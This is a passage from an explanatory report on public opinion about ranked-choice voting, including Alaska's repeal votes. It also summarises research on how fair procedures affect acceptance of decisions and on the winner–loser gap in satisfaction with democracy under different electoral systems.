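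Advocacy groups sponsored much of the favourable evidence, including the New York and Alaskan polls. Unite NY, which commissioned the Zogby poll, also had an interest in the result. But sponsorship can't explain the whole gap. Unite America, which funds electoral reform, says it commissioned the 2021 New York exit poll with Common Cause. Its institute also belongs to the Electoral Reform Research Group, which published the result of 78 per cent to 22. Portland's city auditor, which had no campaign to defend, found that 67 per cent of voters were satisfied with ranked-choice voting. Sponsors probably influence which questions pollsters ask and which answers reach the headline more than they influence the answers themselves.

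Real elections also give people more reason to rank. Ranking ten possible presidents for a survey takes effort and gains the respondent nothing. Most participants in the 2020 experiment presumably supported Trump or Biden, and a second choice doesn't matter if a voter's favourite reaches the final round. In New York's 2025 primary, 82 per cent of those polled ranked at least two candidates for mayor, and 58 per cent of these said that ranking let them vote for candidates who shared their values. However, exit polls leave out people who stayed at home. Turnout in Portland's District 1, where fewer people understood the ballot very well, was 43 per cent, against 64 to 66 per cent in the other districts. Nobody knows whether the ballot kept anyone away, but the exit polls may under-represent its critics there.

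Party membership explains little of the disagreement. The 2025 New York poll covered only Democratic primary voters, but just 28 per cent of Democrats preferred the ranked ballot in the 2020 national experiment.

### Fairness and trust

The experiments provide most of the evidence on fairness. In 2020, participants rated both plurality and ranked-choice voting positively, but they rated plurality clearly fairer, and the longer description did not change this. Yet 49 per cent also thought it very or extremely important that the winner have a majority, which plurality doesn't guarantee. Older people were the most likely both to value majority winners and to rate plurality as fair, so they may not have connected the principle with the rule. Ranked-choice voting guarantees a majority only among ballots that still list a remaining candidate, so a person could also reasonably feel that neither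 rule meets the requirement.

Even researchers sometimes blur the difference between fairness and satisfaction. Anthony and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with each ballot in 2021, but at one point they call the answers "fairness ratings".

There is even less evidence about trust. Exit polls can't measure trust in a count that hasn't happened yet. IVN's *Ranked Choice Voting Gets Positive Review in NYC, Despite Tally Blunder* reports the 2021 New York figures alongside a counting mistake by officials, but pollsters had questioned people as they voted, so the approval doesn't show that trust survived the mistake. In 2025 SurveyUSA finished its interviews four days before the city released the ranked count, in which Zohran Mamdani's lead over Andrew Cuomo grew from 8 points to 12. *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes*, a survey experiment by Simmons and Transue, found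 "some support" for the idea that taking part in a ranked election affects how people see democracy, which is a broader attitude than trust in a particular count.

### Age, race and party

Age divides Americans on ranked-choice voting more than anything else researchers have measured. In the 2020 experiment, slightly more than 40 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 preferred the ranked ballot, compared with 6.5 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Support was also higher among graduates, at 31 per cent, than among people with no more than a high-school degree, at 17 per cent. In New York, though, 94 per cent of voters over 60 found the ballot simple in 2021, so older people's dislike doesn't seem to come only from difficulty using it.

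Differences by race are smaller and depend on what people have just read. In the 2021 experiment, reading that ranked voting helps to elect more women and people of colour raised support by 10 to 15 percentage points among Latino, Black and Asian American respondents, but by only about 3 points among white respondents. Reading that the rule confuses some people lowered support by 4 points at most. The percentages in the earlier table include people who read these messages. If a third of each group read each message and a third read neither, removing the messages' estimated effects would shrink the gap between Black and white respondents from 4 points to about 1, while Asian American respondents would still be about 10 points more favourable than white ones.

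The partisan gap was already wide in 2020, when fewer than 7 per cent of Republicans preferred the ranked ballot, a quarter of the share among Democrats. In 2021 Anthony and colleagues found that strong Democrats were more favourable than strong Republicans by 20 points among white respondents and 12 points among Asian Americans, but that party made no difference among Black or Latino respondents. The single vote also won in Blais and colleagues' survey of Super Tuesday voters and other Americans, but preferences there had little relationship with party.

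Maine's adoption of ranked-choice voting helps explain the division. Democrats there largely supported the rule and Republicans strongly opposed it at the time, so voters could follow their party before they had much experience with it. Republicans were less hostile where their party had taken a less firm position. In the Zogby poll, for example, 69 per cent of New York City's Republicans approved of ranked ballots.

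### Alaska after the 2022 special election

Alaska's first ranked election, in August 2022, gave Republicans a specific grievance. Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024) reports that the Democrat Mary Peltola won 40.2 per cent of first choices, the Republican Sarah Palin 31.2 and another Republican, Nick Begich, 28.5. Officials eliminated Begich, who was last, and transferred his ballots. About half of his voters had ranked Palin second, 30 per cent had ranked Peltola second and 21 per cent had ranked no second choice, so Peltola won with 51.5 per cent of the remaining ballots.

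Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, called ranked-choice voting "a scam to rig elections" after Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won Alaska's 2022 special House election even though 60 per cent of voters had chosen a Republican. His argument assumes that those voters preferred any Republican to a Democrat. Sarah Palin trailed Peltola by 9 points in first choices, so she needed to lead her by about 32 points among voters who had ranked the other Republican, Nick Begich, first. She led by about 20. Peltola would also have won under plurality with the same three candidates.

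Republicans have a better complaint about Alaska's primaries. The reform that introduced ranked-choice voting also replaced party primaries with an open one, from which the top four candidates advance, so the party could no longer make sure that only one Republican reached the final ballot. Many critics do not separate the two changes. A leader of the repeal campaign, whose petition Palin was the first to sign, told PolitiFact that the special election had left Republicans feeling "disenfranchised" by ranked-choice voting.

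Two statewide votes provide a rough measure of opinion since then. In November 2024, Alaska's ranked-choice system survived a repeal vote by 743 votes after a recount, according to KTOO's *The recount is over. Alaska will keep ranked choice voting* (2024). If the exit poll from that election is accurate, 84 per cent of voters found the rule simple. Since 49.9 per cent voted for repeal, at least a third of voters must have found the rule simple and still voted to abolish the system.

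The 2024 vote did not divide neatly by party. *Alaskans Keep Their Model Election System* (Lee 2024), a commentary by a supporter of the system, reports that about 55 per cent of Alaskans voted for Trump. Even if everyone else voted to keep the system, at least one Trump voter in eleven must have done so too. Several prominent Republicans had defended it, including Senator Lisa Murkowski, who gains from votes outside her party. *Alaskans vote to keep ranked choice voting, open primaries* (Mueller 2026) reports that Begich won Peltola's seat under the system in 2024 but still backed repeal in 2026. He may expect to do better under party primaries, or he may be following his party.

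Alaskans again rejected repeal of ranked-choice voting on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026), although Trump had campaigned against the system for years. KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of votes were against repeal with 52 per cent of precincts counted. Confusion had been a prominent complaint, partly because two candidates called Dan Sullivan were running for the same Senate seat.

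Money may have affected both results. In 2024 the system's defenders outspent its opponents by a hundred to one, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska's ranked choice repeal measure fails by 664 votes* (2024). By late October 2026 they had raised $10.4 million, about four times the nearly $2.6 million raised by the main group seeking repeal. The defenders seem to have done at least as well with a much smaller advantage, so spending is unlikely to be the only reason the system survived.

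Elsewhere, voters who had not used the rule in state elections mostly turned it down. In November 2024, measures that combined it with new primaries lost by 55 per cent to 45 in Colorado, 69 to 31 in Idaho and 54 to 46 in Nevada, according to Reason's *Ranked Choice Voting Initiatives Massively Fail* (2024). Only Washington, D.C., voted to adopt it. In Alaska, 50.6 per cent voted for the system in 2020, before they had used it, and 50.1 per cent voted to keep it four years later, after two rounds of elections. Some Alaskans may have changed their minds in each direction, but overall support barely changed, so their experience with the system may not be why they kept it. All of these votes were also about more than ranking. An Alaskan who liked ranked ballots but wanted party primaries back had no way to vote for that, and in 2026 repeal would also have removed rules on disclosing campaign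 donors.

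## Fair procedures and the acceptance of unwelcome decisions

Almost half of those who voted on Alaska's election system in 2024 wanted to repeal it, but repeal failed and they still have to vote under it. According to procedural justice theory, people accept a decision they opposed more readily if they think the authorities reached it fairly. If this holds for voting rules, people could be more willing to accept results they dislike when they consider the rule fair.

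### From courtrooms to public decisions

The theory began with research on legal disputes. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported experiments that compared courtroom procedures. In some, the two sides presented their own evidence, as in American trials, while in others a judge or investigator gathered it, as in much of continental Europe. People thought the first kind was fairer, even when the verdict went against them. The judge decided the case in both, so the first kind gave the parties more control over the process but not over the decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued this control mainly because it helped them get a fair result.

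The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different reason in 1988, which was that people take a fair hearing as a sign that the authority respects them as members of the group. An experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 supports this. Participants who could comment on a work target only after the experimenters had set it thought the procedure fairer than those who couldn't comment at all, though less fair than those who could comment beforehand. Late comments couldn't affect the target, so people must want something besides control. The result is also a warning that an authority may be able to gain approval by holding a hearing it intends to ignore.

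Tyler applied the idea to obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and the courts. Residents who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment. Residents' opinions of the authorities depended more on how fairly they had been treated than on whether they had got what they wanted. The evidence is self-reported, though, and people who like the authorities may remember their treatment as fairer than it was.

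The theory holds that fair procedures should raise acceptance on average, and that they should raise it most among people who dislike the result. These two claims need separate evidence. Suppose half of a town favours a decision, half opposes it, and everyone rates their acceptance from 0 to 10. Under the first claim, a fair procedure should raise the town's average rating. Under the second, it should raise opponents' ratings more than supporters' ratings.

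| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure that helps only losers | Fair procedure that helps everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Losers | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Gap between winners and losers | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Both fair procedures raise the average by a point, but only the first narrows the gap as the theory predicts. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found this narrowing in many of the experiments they reviewed in 1996. Much of that research was about workplaces, where an authority decides something about one person, whereas a tax or school policy affects thousands of people, most of whom never meet those who decide it.

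### Referendums and experts in Sweden

For public decisions, the main challenge to the theory comes from Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016). In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, they argue that governments can do little to win acceptance by changing how they decide. They ran 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with imagined decisions and nine with real ones.

In the first, 312 adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station imagined that their municipality might ban religious symbols in schools. They said whether they favoured a ban, then read what the decision was and whether citizens in a referendum or expert administrators had made it. They then rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The table shows the effects, on scales from 0 to 1.

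| | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance through perceived fairness | Other effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts | 0.285 | 0.108 | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| Preferred result instead of the opposite | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.323 | 0.397 |

The third column is the second multiplied by 0.378, the difference in acceptance between people who thought the process completely fair and people who thought it completely unfair, other things being equal. The referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points on the original seven-point scale, and getting the preferred result raised it by 2.4 points.

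The second row also shows why earlier research could make procedures look more influential. People who got what they wanted thought the process fairer, so a study that only relates perceived fairness to acceptance partly measures the effect of the outcome. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of a decision. Their own figure of 0.378 has a similar weakness because they couldn't assign perceptions at random, but the totals in the last column don't depend on that figure.

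Esaiasson and colleagues write that the result consistently had about twice the effect of the procedure, though in their first experiment it had four times the effect. They could distinguish the total effect of a direct vote from zero in only three of the first nine experiments, which is weak support for the claim that fair procedures make people more willing to accept decisions. They also found no sign that fair procedures helped losers more than winners.

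For the real decisions, the researchers gave Swedish school classes an average of $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration. After about twenty minutes of discussion, each class's decision was made by a randomly assigned method. In two comparisons with a decision by experts, a direct vote raised perceived fairness by 0.21 and 0.27, but its total effect on acceptance was 0.04 in one and −0.04 in the other. The students evidently thought a vote was fairer but were no more willing to accept the result. However, only 33 classes took part, and some comparisons used as few as six, so one or two unusual classes could have affected the results.

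Deliberation, in which people discuss the reasons for and against before anyone decides, is another common proposal for increasing acceptance. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam's *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* studied it alongside direct voting in small groups. Among the school classes, discussion made a decision by experts seem fairer, but it had no clear effect on perceived fairness when the class itself voted. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a chance to speak adds little for people who already have a vote.

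Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports similar results from two survey experiments with the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

### Results that favour procedure

Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, modelled their experiment on the Swedish ones and got the opposite result. In the months before Portugal's local elections of October 2017, 939 people imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring old buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, so those who preferred restoration were the losers. Some respondents read about a fair or an unfair version of one part of the process:

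- The mayor either let citizens speak at a public meeting or decided at once behind closed doors.
- The mayor consulted either independent experts or only local leaders from the mayor's own party.
- The council published the documents either before the decision or only afterwards, to people who asked.

In the first comparison, the fair version raised satisfaction with the council by 0.42 standard deviations in total, and getting the preferred project raised it by 0.20. The other two comparisons gave similar results, as did a question about voting for the mayor. Fairness made the outcome matter less only in the comparison about documents, where the reduction was barely statistically significant. The researchers recruited respondents through social networks, so the sample doesn't represent the Portuguese public.

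In the Swiss survey that Weil and Hänggli Fricker ran on municipal budgets, procedure mattered even more. Getting one's favourite project instead of one's least favourite raised the legitimacy score by 0.36 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gain from holding a majority vote instead of leaving the decision to the town executive. People who got their least favourite project after a vote by ranking gave an estimated score of 0.36, almost the same as the 0.39 from people who got their favourite after a majority vote. Voting raised the score at least as much for losers as for winners, but letting citizens propose the projects raised it only among people who got the result they wanted.

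### Votes that people had reason to distrust

These studies mostly asked people whether they would go along with a decision. *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022) observed whether people followed a rule when doing so cost them money. In each group of 100 people online, half would receive ten lottery tickets each and half none, and one of the 500 tickets would win £100. Before learning which half they were in, participants decided whether, if they received tickets, they would give three, worth 60 pence on average, to someone with none.

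Participants then voted on a code of conduct that asked either everyone to give or nobody to give, with no punishment for ignoring it. They made the choice about the tickets again, once for each code in case it won. Before the code, 61 per cent chose to give. After an honest majority vote, 85 per cent followed the code that asked them to give.

In three other groups, the researchers interfered with the vote. Compliance with the code to give was 10 percentage points lower when they counted only the votes of people who paid 20 pence, 12 points lower when they offered people 20 pence to reverse their vote, and 9 points lower when they ignored votes from people with household incomes of £40,000 or less. It was also 10 points lower in a fifth group, where the computer chose the code by a coin flip, so a corrupted vote produced about as much compliance as no vote. That comparison is less reliable,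 however, because the coin-flip group took part more than a year after the others.

The interference had no consistent effect on compliance with the code against giving. After an honest vote, 70 per cent followed it, the same as after a coin flip. People tended to follow this code if they expected others to, and the interference didn't change what they expected. How people choose a rule may therefore matter only for some rules. Legitimacy may matter more for a rule under which people give something up than for one that lets them keep it.

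Two things explained most of the loss of compliance. People whose own vote didn't count were about 10 percentage points less likely to comply, although some of them had chosen not to pay or had taken the bribe, and may have been less cooperative anyway. People who thought the interference had distorted the result were also less likely to comply, but participants often overestimated the distortion. When the researchers ignored poorer people's votes, the share of votes for giving changed by only three percentage points, but 53 per cent of participants believed it had changed by more than ten. The interference never changed which code won.

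The experiment gives little support to the claim that fair procedures help losers most. After an honest vote, 56 per cent of people who had voted against giving followed the code to give, as did 96 per cent of those who had voted for it. Interference lowered compliance by 9 percentage points among opponents and 11 among supporters, though with only 109 opponents, their drop could be due to chance. The drop was largest among people who had voted for giving but had not given at first. An honest vote may therefore do more to hold supporters to what they voted for than to reconcile opponents to the result.

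### Why the studies disagree

The table compares three of the experiments. They use different units, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Procedures compared | What people rated | Effect of procedure | Effect of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, religious symbols | Referendum or experts | Willingness to accept the decision | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Portugal, mayor's project | Public meeting or closed doors | Satisfaction with the council | 0.42 | 0.20 |
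| Switzerland, town budget | Majority vote or town executive | Influence, fairness, trust and acceptance combined | 1.40 | 0.36 |

The studies asked people to rate different things. The Swiss score includes agreement with "I could influence the outcome", which a vote makes true almost by definition. In Portugal, people rated the council, and a person can think well of a council that listens while still rejecting its decision. Of the three, the Swedish question about accepting and complying with a particular decision most closely matches the theory's claim.

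The worse procedure was also more unfair in some studies than in others. Most people would think a mayor who consults only party allies is behaving badly, whereas Swedes may consider an expert administrator a proper person to decide. In the Swedish research, the procedure changed perceived fairness in 13 of the 15 experiments that compared different kinds of decision-maker, but in only six of the 12 that varied details within one kind, such as whether a vote was secret or open. Small procedural changes often go unnoticed or don't seem important.

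The result matters more on some issues than on others. Few people are outraged by a ramp at the town hall, even if they would have preferred to restore a historic building instead. People have stronger convictions about religious symbols, and the psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that a fair procedure makes little difference to those with a strong moral conviction about the result.

The issue being decided seems to have affected the results more than whether the stakes were real. When Swedish students only imagined deciding between charity and a celebration, a vote had a total effect on acceptance of −0.01 compared with a decision by experts, close to the 0.04 and −0.04 in the classes that had real money. In imagined decisions about religious symbols, the effect was between 0.08 and 0.18. Imagined decisions may still exaggerate the effect of procedures, because a vignette draws attention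 to how the authorities decided, which people often don't know in everyday life.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare a vote with. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that it should be compared with a decision by elected representatives, the usual alternative, rather than with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In their twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants thought a process that involved citizens was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the result. The first experiment used a contentious case, a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in the respondent's own municipality.

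In the last column of this section's first table, losers are five points less accepting than winners but a point more accepting than under the unfair procedure. The fair procedure therefore looks like a failure if the aim is to close the gap between winners and losers, but a slight improvement compared with the unfair procedure. Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness, so their results don't contradict the Swedish finding that a vote can seem fairer without making people much more willing to accept the outcome.

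The size of an effect on one person is also a poor guide to how much a government can achieve. If 60 per cent of a town wants a ban and 40 per cent doesn't, the Swedish figures imply that choosing the majority's option instead of the minority's raises average acceptance by 0.08, because out of every 100 people 60 gain 0.397 and 40 lose it. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raises it by 0.10, because everybody gains a little. A government can improve the procedure for both sides, but it can't please both by choosing a different result. Esaiasson and colleagues could reply that referendums are rare, and that the more realistic choice, between decisions by experts and by elected representatives, hardly affected acceptance.

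A fair process may increase support for a decision even among people who don't take part in it. *Fair Process Matters* reports two experiments on constitution drafting in six countries, in which the researchers surveyed the same people more than once. Taking part had little effect on support for the constitution, but signs that the process was fair had a significant positive effect, whether or not participation had changed the text. This fits Lind and Tyler's explanation better than Thibaut and Walker's. It also means an authority could gain support just by appearing fair.

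### What this means for choosing a voting rule

Almost all of this research compares voting with not voting, or an honest vote with a corrupted one. It therefore supports holding a vote and counting it honestly, but helps little in choosing between plurality, the Borda count and approval voting. The Swedish experiments varied whether the vote was secret, whether people discussed the question first and whether the debate was spiteful, but not how the ballots were counted.

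Weil and Hänggli Fricker compared voting rules, but the ranked vote's small advantage over the majority vote could have been due to chance. They had about 60 ratings of each rule and would have needed several hundred to tell. A change of counting method is also the kind of detail that made no difference to perceived fairness in half of the Swedish comparisons. People with strong views about ballots might notice it more.

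The other experiments could not have tested voting rules even with more participants. The Gothenburg, Portuguese and lottery experiments gave people only two options, and the common rules produce the same winner when there are two. The Swiss survey had five projects, but it showed each respondent either their favourite or their least favourite as the winner, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a second choice.

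Voting rules may affect acceptance mainly by changing who gets their second choice. Suppose the nine voters from the first section rate their acceptance of a decision at 8 if their favourite wins, 6 if their second choice wins and 3 if their last choice wins. Average acceptance is 5.2 under plurality, where A wins, and 6.4 under the Borda count, where B wins, even if the voters think the two rules equally fair. The rating of 6 for a second choice is a guess, and the Borda count's advantage disappears if people resent a second choice almost as much as a last one.

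## How election losers judge the system under different voting rules

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who lose an election to accept the result and the system that produced it. They also have to live with the hundreds of decisions that the government they voted against will make over the next few years. Winners have little reason to reject a system that has just put their party in power, so democracies depend heavily on how losers respond.

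Researchers usually measure consent indirectly, by asking people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country and comparing the answers of winners and losers. The difference is called the winner–loser gap. If defeat is easier to bear under some voting rules, the gap should be smaller in countries that use those rules.

### Calculating the gap

Most surveys offer four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". Researchers also ask which party people voted for and check whether it joined the government. In the simplest version, they take the percentage of winners who are very or fairly satisfied and subtract the percentage of losers who are. They usually adjust for age, sex and education, in case winners and losers differ in these. The table shows three imaginary countries.

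| Country | Voters whose party governs | Winners satisfied | Losers satisfied | Gap | All voters satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First past the post | 40% | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 57% |
| Proportional, contented losers | 55% | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 68% |
| Proportional, lukewarm winners | 55% | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 53% |

The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers is half as large in both proportional countries as in the first-past-the-post country, but losers are more satisfied in only one of them. In the other, the gap is smaller because winners are less satisfied, and fewer voters are satisfied overall than under first past the post. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that losers are more satisfied.

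Some researchers compare average scores instead of percentages. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where the step from "fairly satisfied" to "not very satisfied" is a third of the scale. If 15 in every 100 losers move down that step, the percentage satisfied falls by 15 points but the average score falls by only 0.05, so a gap in percentages can't be compared directly with a gap in average scores.

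### Who counts as a loser

Under first past the post, one party usually forms the government and supporters of all the others have lost. Under proportional representation, a party may gain votes but stay in opposition, lose votes but join a coalition, or do well but worse than the polls had suggested. In 2014 the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party, raised their share of the vote from 5.7 to 12.9 per cent, although every other party had promised not to work with them. Researchers would normally classify their voters as losers, but Bäckström (2025), in *Sore losers on election night?*, points out that they clearly didn't see themselves that way.

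The largest party can end up in opposition, as Labour did in the Netherlands after the elections of 1977 and 1982. *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern 2019), a review of two decades of research, describes a study of voters in Canada, Germany and Spain. Voting for the largest party had the most effect on whether people felt they had won, but their party joining the government or gaining votes or seats also mattered. Feeling like a winner may have little effect on opinions of the system, however, since according to Bäckström there is no firm evidence that people become more supportive of it when their party gains votes.

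Voters can also change their minds about whether they won. The far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) came first in Austria's 2024 election with 28.8 per cent of the vote. Partheymüller and Kritzinger (2026), in *When Populists Win but Are Excluded From Power*, report that 85 per cent of FPÖ voters considered the party a winner shortly after the election. In March 2025, after three other parties had formed a government, only 21 per cent did, and 45 per cent considered it a loser.

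### Consensual and majoritarian democracies

The political scientist Arend Lijphart distinguished majoritarian democracies, where one party usually governs alone, from consensual democracies, where parties share power. Proportional elections are one of ten features he used to tell them apart. Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, used his index to compare survey answers in eleven European democracies. Losers were less satisfied with democracy than winners, but the gap was smaller in consensual countries, where losers were more satisfied and winners less satisfied than in majoritarian ones.

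Lijphart, citing this study, estimated that the gap was more than 16 percentage points smaller in a typical consensual democracy than in a typical majoritarian one. This is the best-known estimate of how much the type of system matters, but it reflects a whole set of institutions, and the voting rule is only one of them.

Christopher Anderson, André Blais and three colleagues extended the comparison in a 2005 book. They used a survey from 1999 and 2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, according to *Losers' Consent*, a summary of the book by the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Van der Meer and Kern report that the team also found that the gap between winners and losers depended on how proportional the elections were, how many bodies could veto a government's decisions, and whether the country was federal.

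Later studies disagree, mostly about proportional elections. Bernauer and Vatter found in 2012 that the gap between winners and losers was smaller in countries with referendums and broad coalitions, but not in those with more proportional elections. Two other studies in the review found that proportionality made no difference, and a third found that the type of system stopped mattering once the researchers controlled for economic inequality. A 2018 study that used Lijphart's power-sharing measure as a whole did find a smaller gap in countries that shared more power. Van der Meer and Kern conclude that consensual government might explain the gap, but that the effect tends to disappear when researchers test particular institutions.

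There is more agreement that winners are part of the explanation. *Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy*, by Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville, found that the gap is smaller in better-functioning democracies because losers there are more satisfied and winners less satisfied. The paper compared good and bad democracies, not voting rules, but it shows that the lukewarm winners in the table may be real.

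### Seats, coalitions and changes of government

The simplest reason for losers to be happier under proportional representation is that their party probably won some seats, as Farrer and Zingher (2018) argue. In 2015 the UK Independence Party won 12.6 per cent of the British vote and less than 0.2 per cent of the seats. Parties with about 13 per cent of the vote won 14.0 per cent of the seats in Sweden in 2014 and 13.3 per cent in the Netherlands in 2017. None of these parties entered government, but the Swedish and Dutch parties' voters had far more representatives in parliament.

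Blais and two colleagues found support for this explanation in 2017. Voters' satisfaction depended on whether their party had seats and on whether it led the government. Voters whose party joined a government as a junior partner gained no more satisfaction than those whose party had seats in opposition.

This finding makes it less likely that coalitions help by giving more people a party in government. A coalition can narrow the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers without making anyone more satisfied, because the junior partner's voters count as winners. Suppose 30 per cent of voters chose the leading party, 20 per cent chose its junior partner and 50 per cent chose the opposition. If 75 per cent of the leading party's voters are satisfied, and 60 per cent of each of the other two groups, then 69 per cent of winners and 60 per cent of losers are satisfied, a gap of nine points.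 If the leading party governed alone and everyone's satisfaction stayed the same, the junior partner's voters would count as losers and the gap would be 15 points.

Coalitions could also help losers indirectly. Governing parties may need today's opposition as a partner after the next election, which gives them a reason to compromise. Bernauer and Vatter's result for broad coalitions fits this explanation, although their measure combined coalitions with referendums. Coalitions can disappoint winners, however. Singh and Thornton found in 2016 that winners gained less satisfaction from a coalition they felt ambivalent about, and suggested that governments of like-minded parties might do more to build support for democracy.

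Anderson and colleagues' 2005 book reports that losers' support for the system drops especially sharply after a second defeat in a row, and concludes that their views of it get worse the longer the same side stays in power. It is harder to say which voting rule gives losers more turns in office. A defeated government usually leaves office completely under first past the post, while under proportional representation a party can govern for decades with changing partners if other parties refuse to work with some of its rivals. Van der Meer and Kern nevertheless think that repeated defeat is probably less common in consensual systems, because a party doesn't have to come first to enter government. Pedro Magalhães warned that sharing power can reduce confidence in parliament if the parties cooperate so closely that voters can't remove them.

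### How the gap forms and why it has grown

If losers were reacting to an unfair count, their satisfaction should drop when they learn the result. Bäckström tested this with 21 European elections, most of them under proportional systems, that happened to fall during a large survey. He compared people interviewed just before the result was certain with people interviewed just after, and found no immediate drop among losers. Only winners interested in politics became more satisfied straight away, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

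When the government changed, supporters of the old government were still more satisfied than supporters of the new one over the following 30 days, and the usual gap in favour of the winners appeared only some weeks later. When the government was re-elected, its supporters were more satisfied throughout. Daoust and colleagues (2024) compared satisfaction before and after new governments were announced in the Netherlands, Norway and Iceland, where it had been very uncertain which parties would govern. Learning that one had won or lost had an effect indistinguishable from zero.

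The gap seems to last once it has formed. Dahlberg and Linde (2017), in *The dynamics of the winner–loser gap in satisfaction with democracy*, followed the same Swedish voters over a four-year electoral cycle and found that it hardly changed. Bäckström suggests that people adjust their opinions gradually as they hear from politicians, the media and friends on their own side. The changes were larger among people who followed the news less, which fits his theory that they rely more on such cues. The gap reverses after a change of government, so it cannot exist only because supporters of parties that often govern are more contented people.

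In the long run, the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers has grown on average, though it has shrunk in some countries. Dawson combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies and found that the average gap nearly doubled between 1995 and 2024, from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. Winners' satisfaction stayed about the same on average, while losers' satisfaction fell and is now close to that of people who don't vote.

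Voting rules can explain little of this growth, because few countries made large changes to theirs. The gap grew by a similar amount in the United Kingdom, which uses first past the post, and in Poland, which elects its lower house proportionally. In the United Kingdom losers became much less satisfied, while in Poland winners became more satisfied. In the United States both groups became less satisfied and the gap shrank slightly.

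Dawson estimates that a decline in the quality of democratic institutions, such as free expression and fair elections, accounts for 27 per cent of the average growth. Where these protections weaken, losers have more to fear from the winners. The estimate for political polarisation is 17 per cent, but the margin of error runs from below zero to more than 50 per cent. Dawson concludes that institutions are the more likely cause, although polarisation could matter just as much.

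The growth of populist parties may also have contributed. Schäfer and Wenker (2025), in *Losers’ dissent*, found that losing lowers satisfaction more among people who are more populist. They used surveys from many countries and followed the same people over time in Germany and the Netherlands. Both countries have proportional elections, so proportional rules evidently don't protect every loser from disappointment.

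### Separating the voting rule from the country

A comparison between countries can't show that proportional elections cause a smaller gap unless the countries are otherwise alike. Van der Meer and Kern report that the quality of government, meaning how honest and impartial officials are, explains differences in political trust and satisfaction between countries better than anything else. If well-governed countries are more likely to have proportional elections, researchers who ignore this may attribute the effects of good government to the voting rule. There are also few majoritarian countries to compare. Among west European democracies, Britain elects its parliament by first past the post and France usually by a two-round system, so a comparison of eleven countries relies heavily on one or two majoritarian ones.

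The satisfaction question adds to the difficulty. According to Dawson, most scholars consider it a measure of how well people think the system works, not of their support for democracy in principle. Someone who answers "not very satisfied" may be thinking of the voting rule, a corruption scandal or slow hospitals. They may also be dissatisfied because they value democracy highly and think their country falls short of it. Such a person could lose an election and never dispute an honest count.

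Survey timing also affects the results. Van der Meer and Kern noticed that studies using surveys from around election time tend to find no advantage for consensual democracies. Other surveys more often find that citizens there are happier with the system. Elections temporarily raise satisfaction among the whole electorate, which may be why the advantage disappears at those times.

Comparing opinion before and after a country changes its voting rule is a better test, because much else stays the same. New Zealanders thought their political system more responsive in 1996, when they first used proportional representation, than they had in 1993, but their trust in government did not rise in the same way. Opinion of the new system fell soon afterwards, so the 1996 result may partly reflect novelty. In Lesotho, opposition parties won 40 seats in 2002, at the first election after a similar reform,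 and the gap between winners' and losers' views of the system narrowed. But the previous election, in 1998, had given one party 79 of the 80 seats and led to riots and foreign military intervention, so people may have been responding to a peaceful election as much as to the new rule.

Plescia and colleagues avoided these problems with an experiment that showed people randomly chosen election results. Supporters of small parties were more satisfied when seats matched votes, which is the best evidence that seats matter to losers. But the parties were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how losers feel after four years under a government they oppose.

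### Losing to someone who trailed

When an election fills only one post, losers don't have seats or a place in a coalition to console them. The voting rule may still matter to them by changing how their candidate loses. Under ranked-choice voting and the two-round runoff, a candidate who trails in the first count can still win, which political scientists call a come-from-behind victory. In the nine-voter example, A leads C by four votes to three, but C wins by five to four after B is eliminated.

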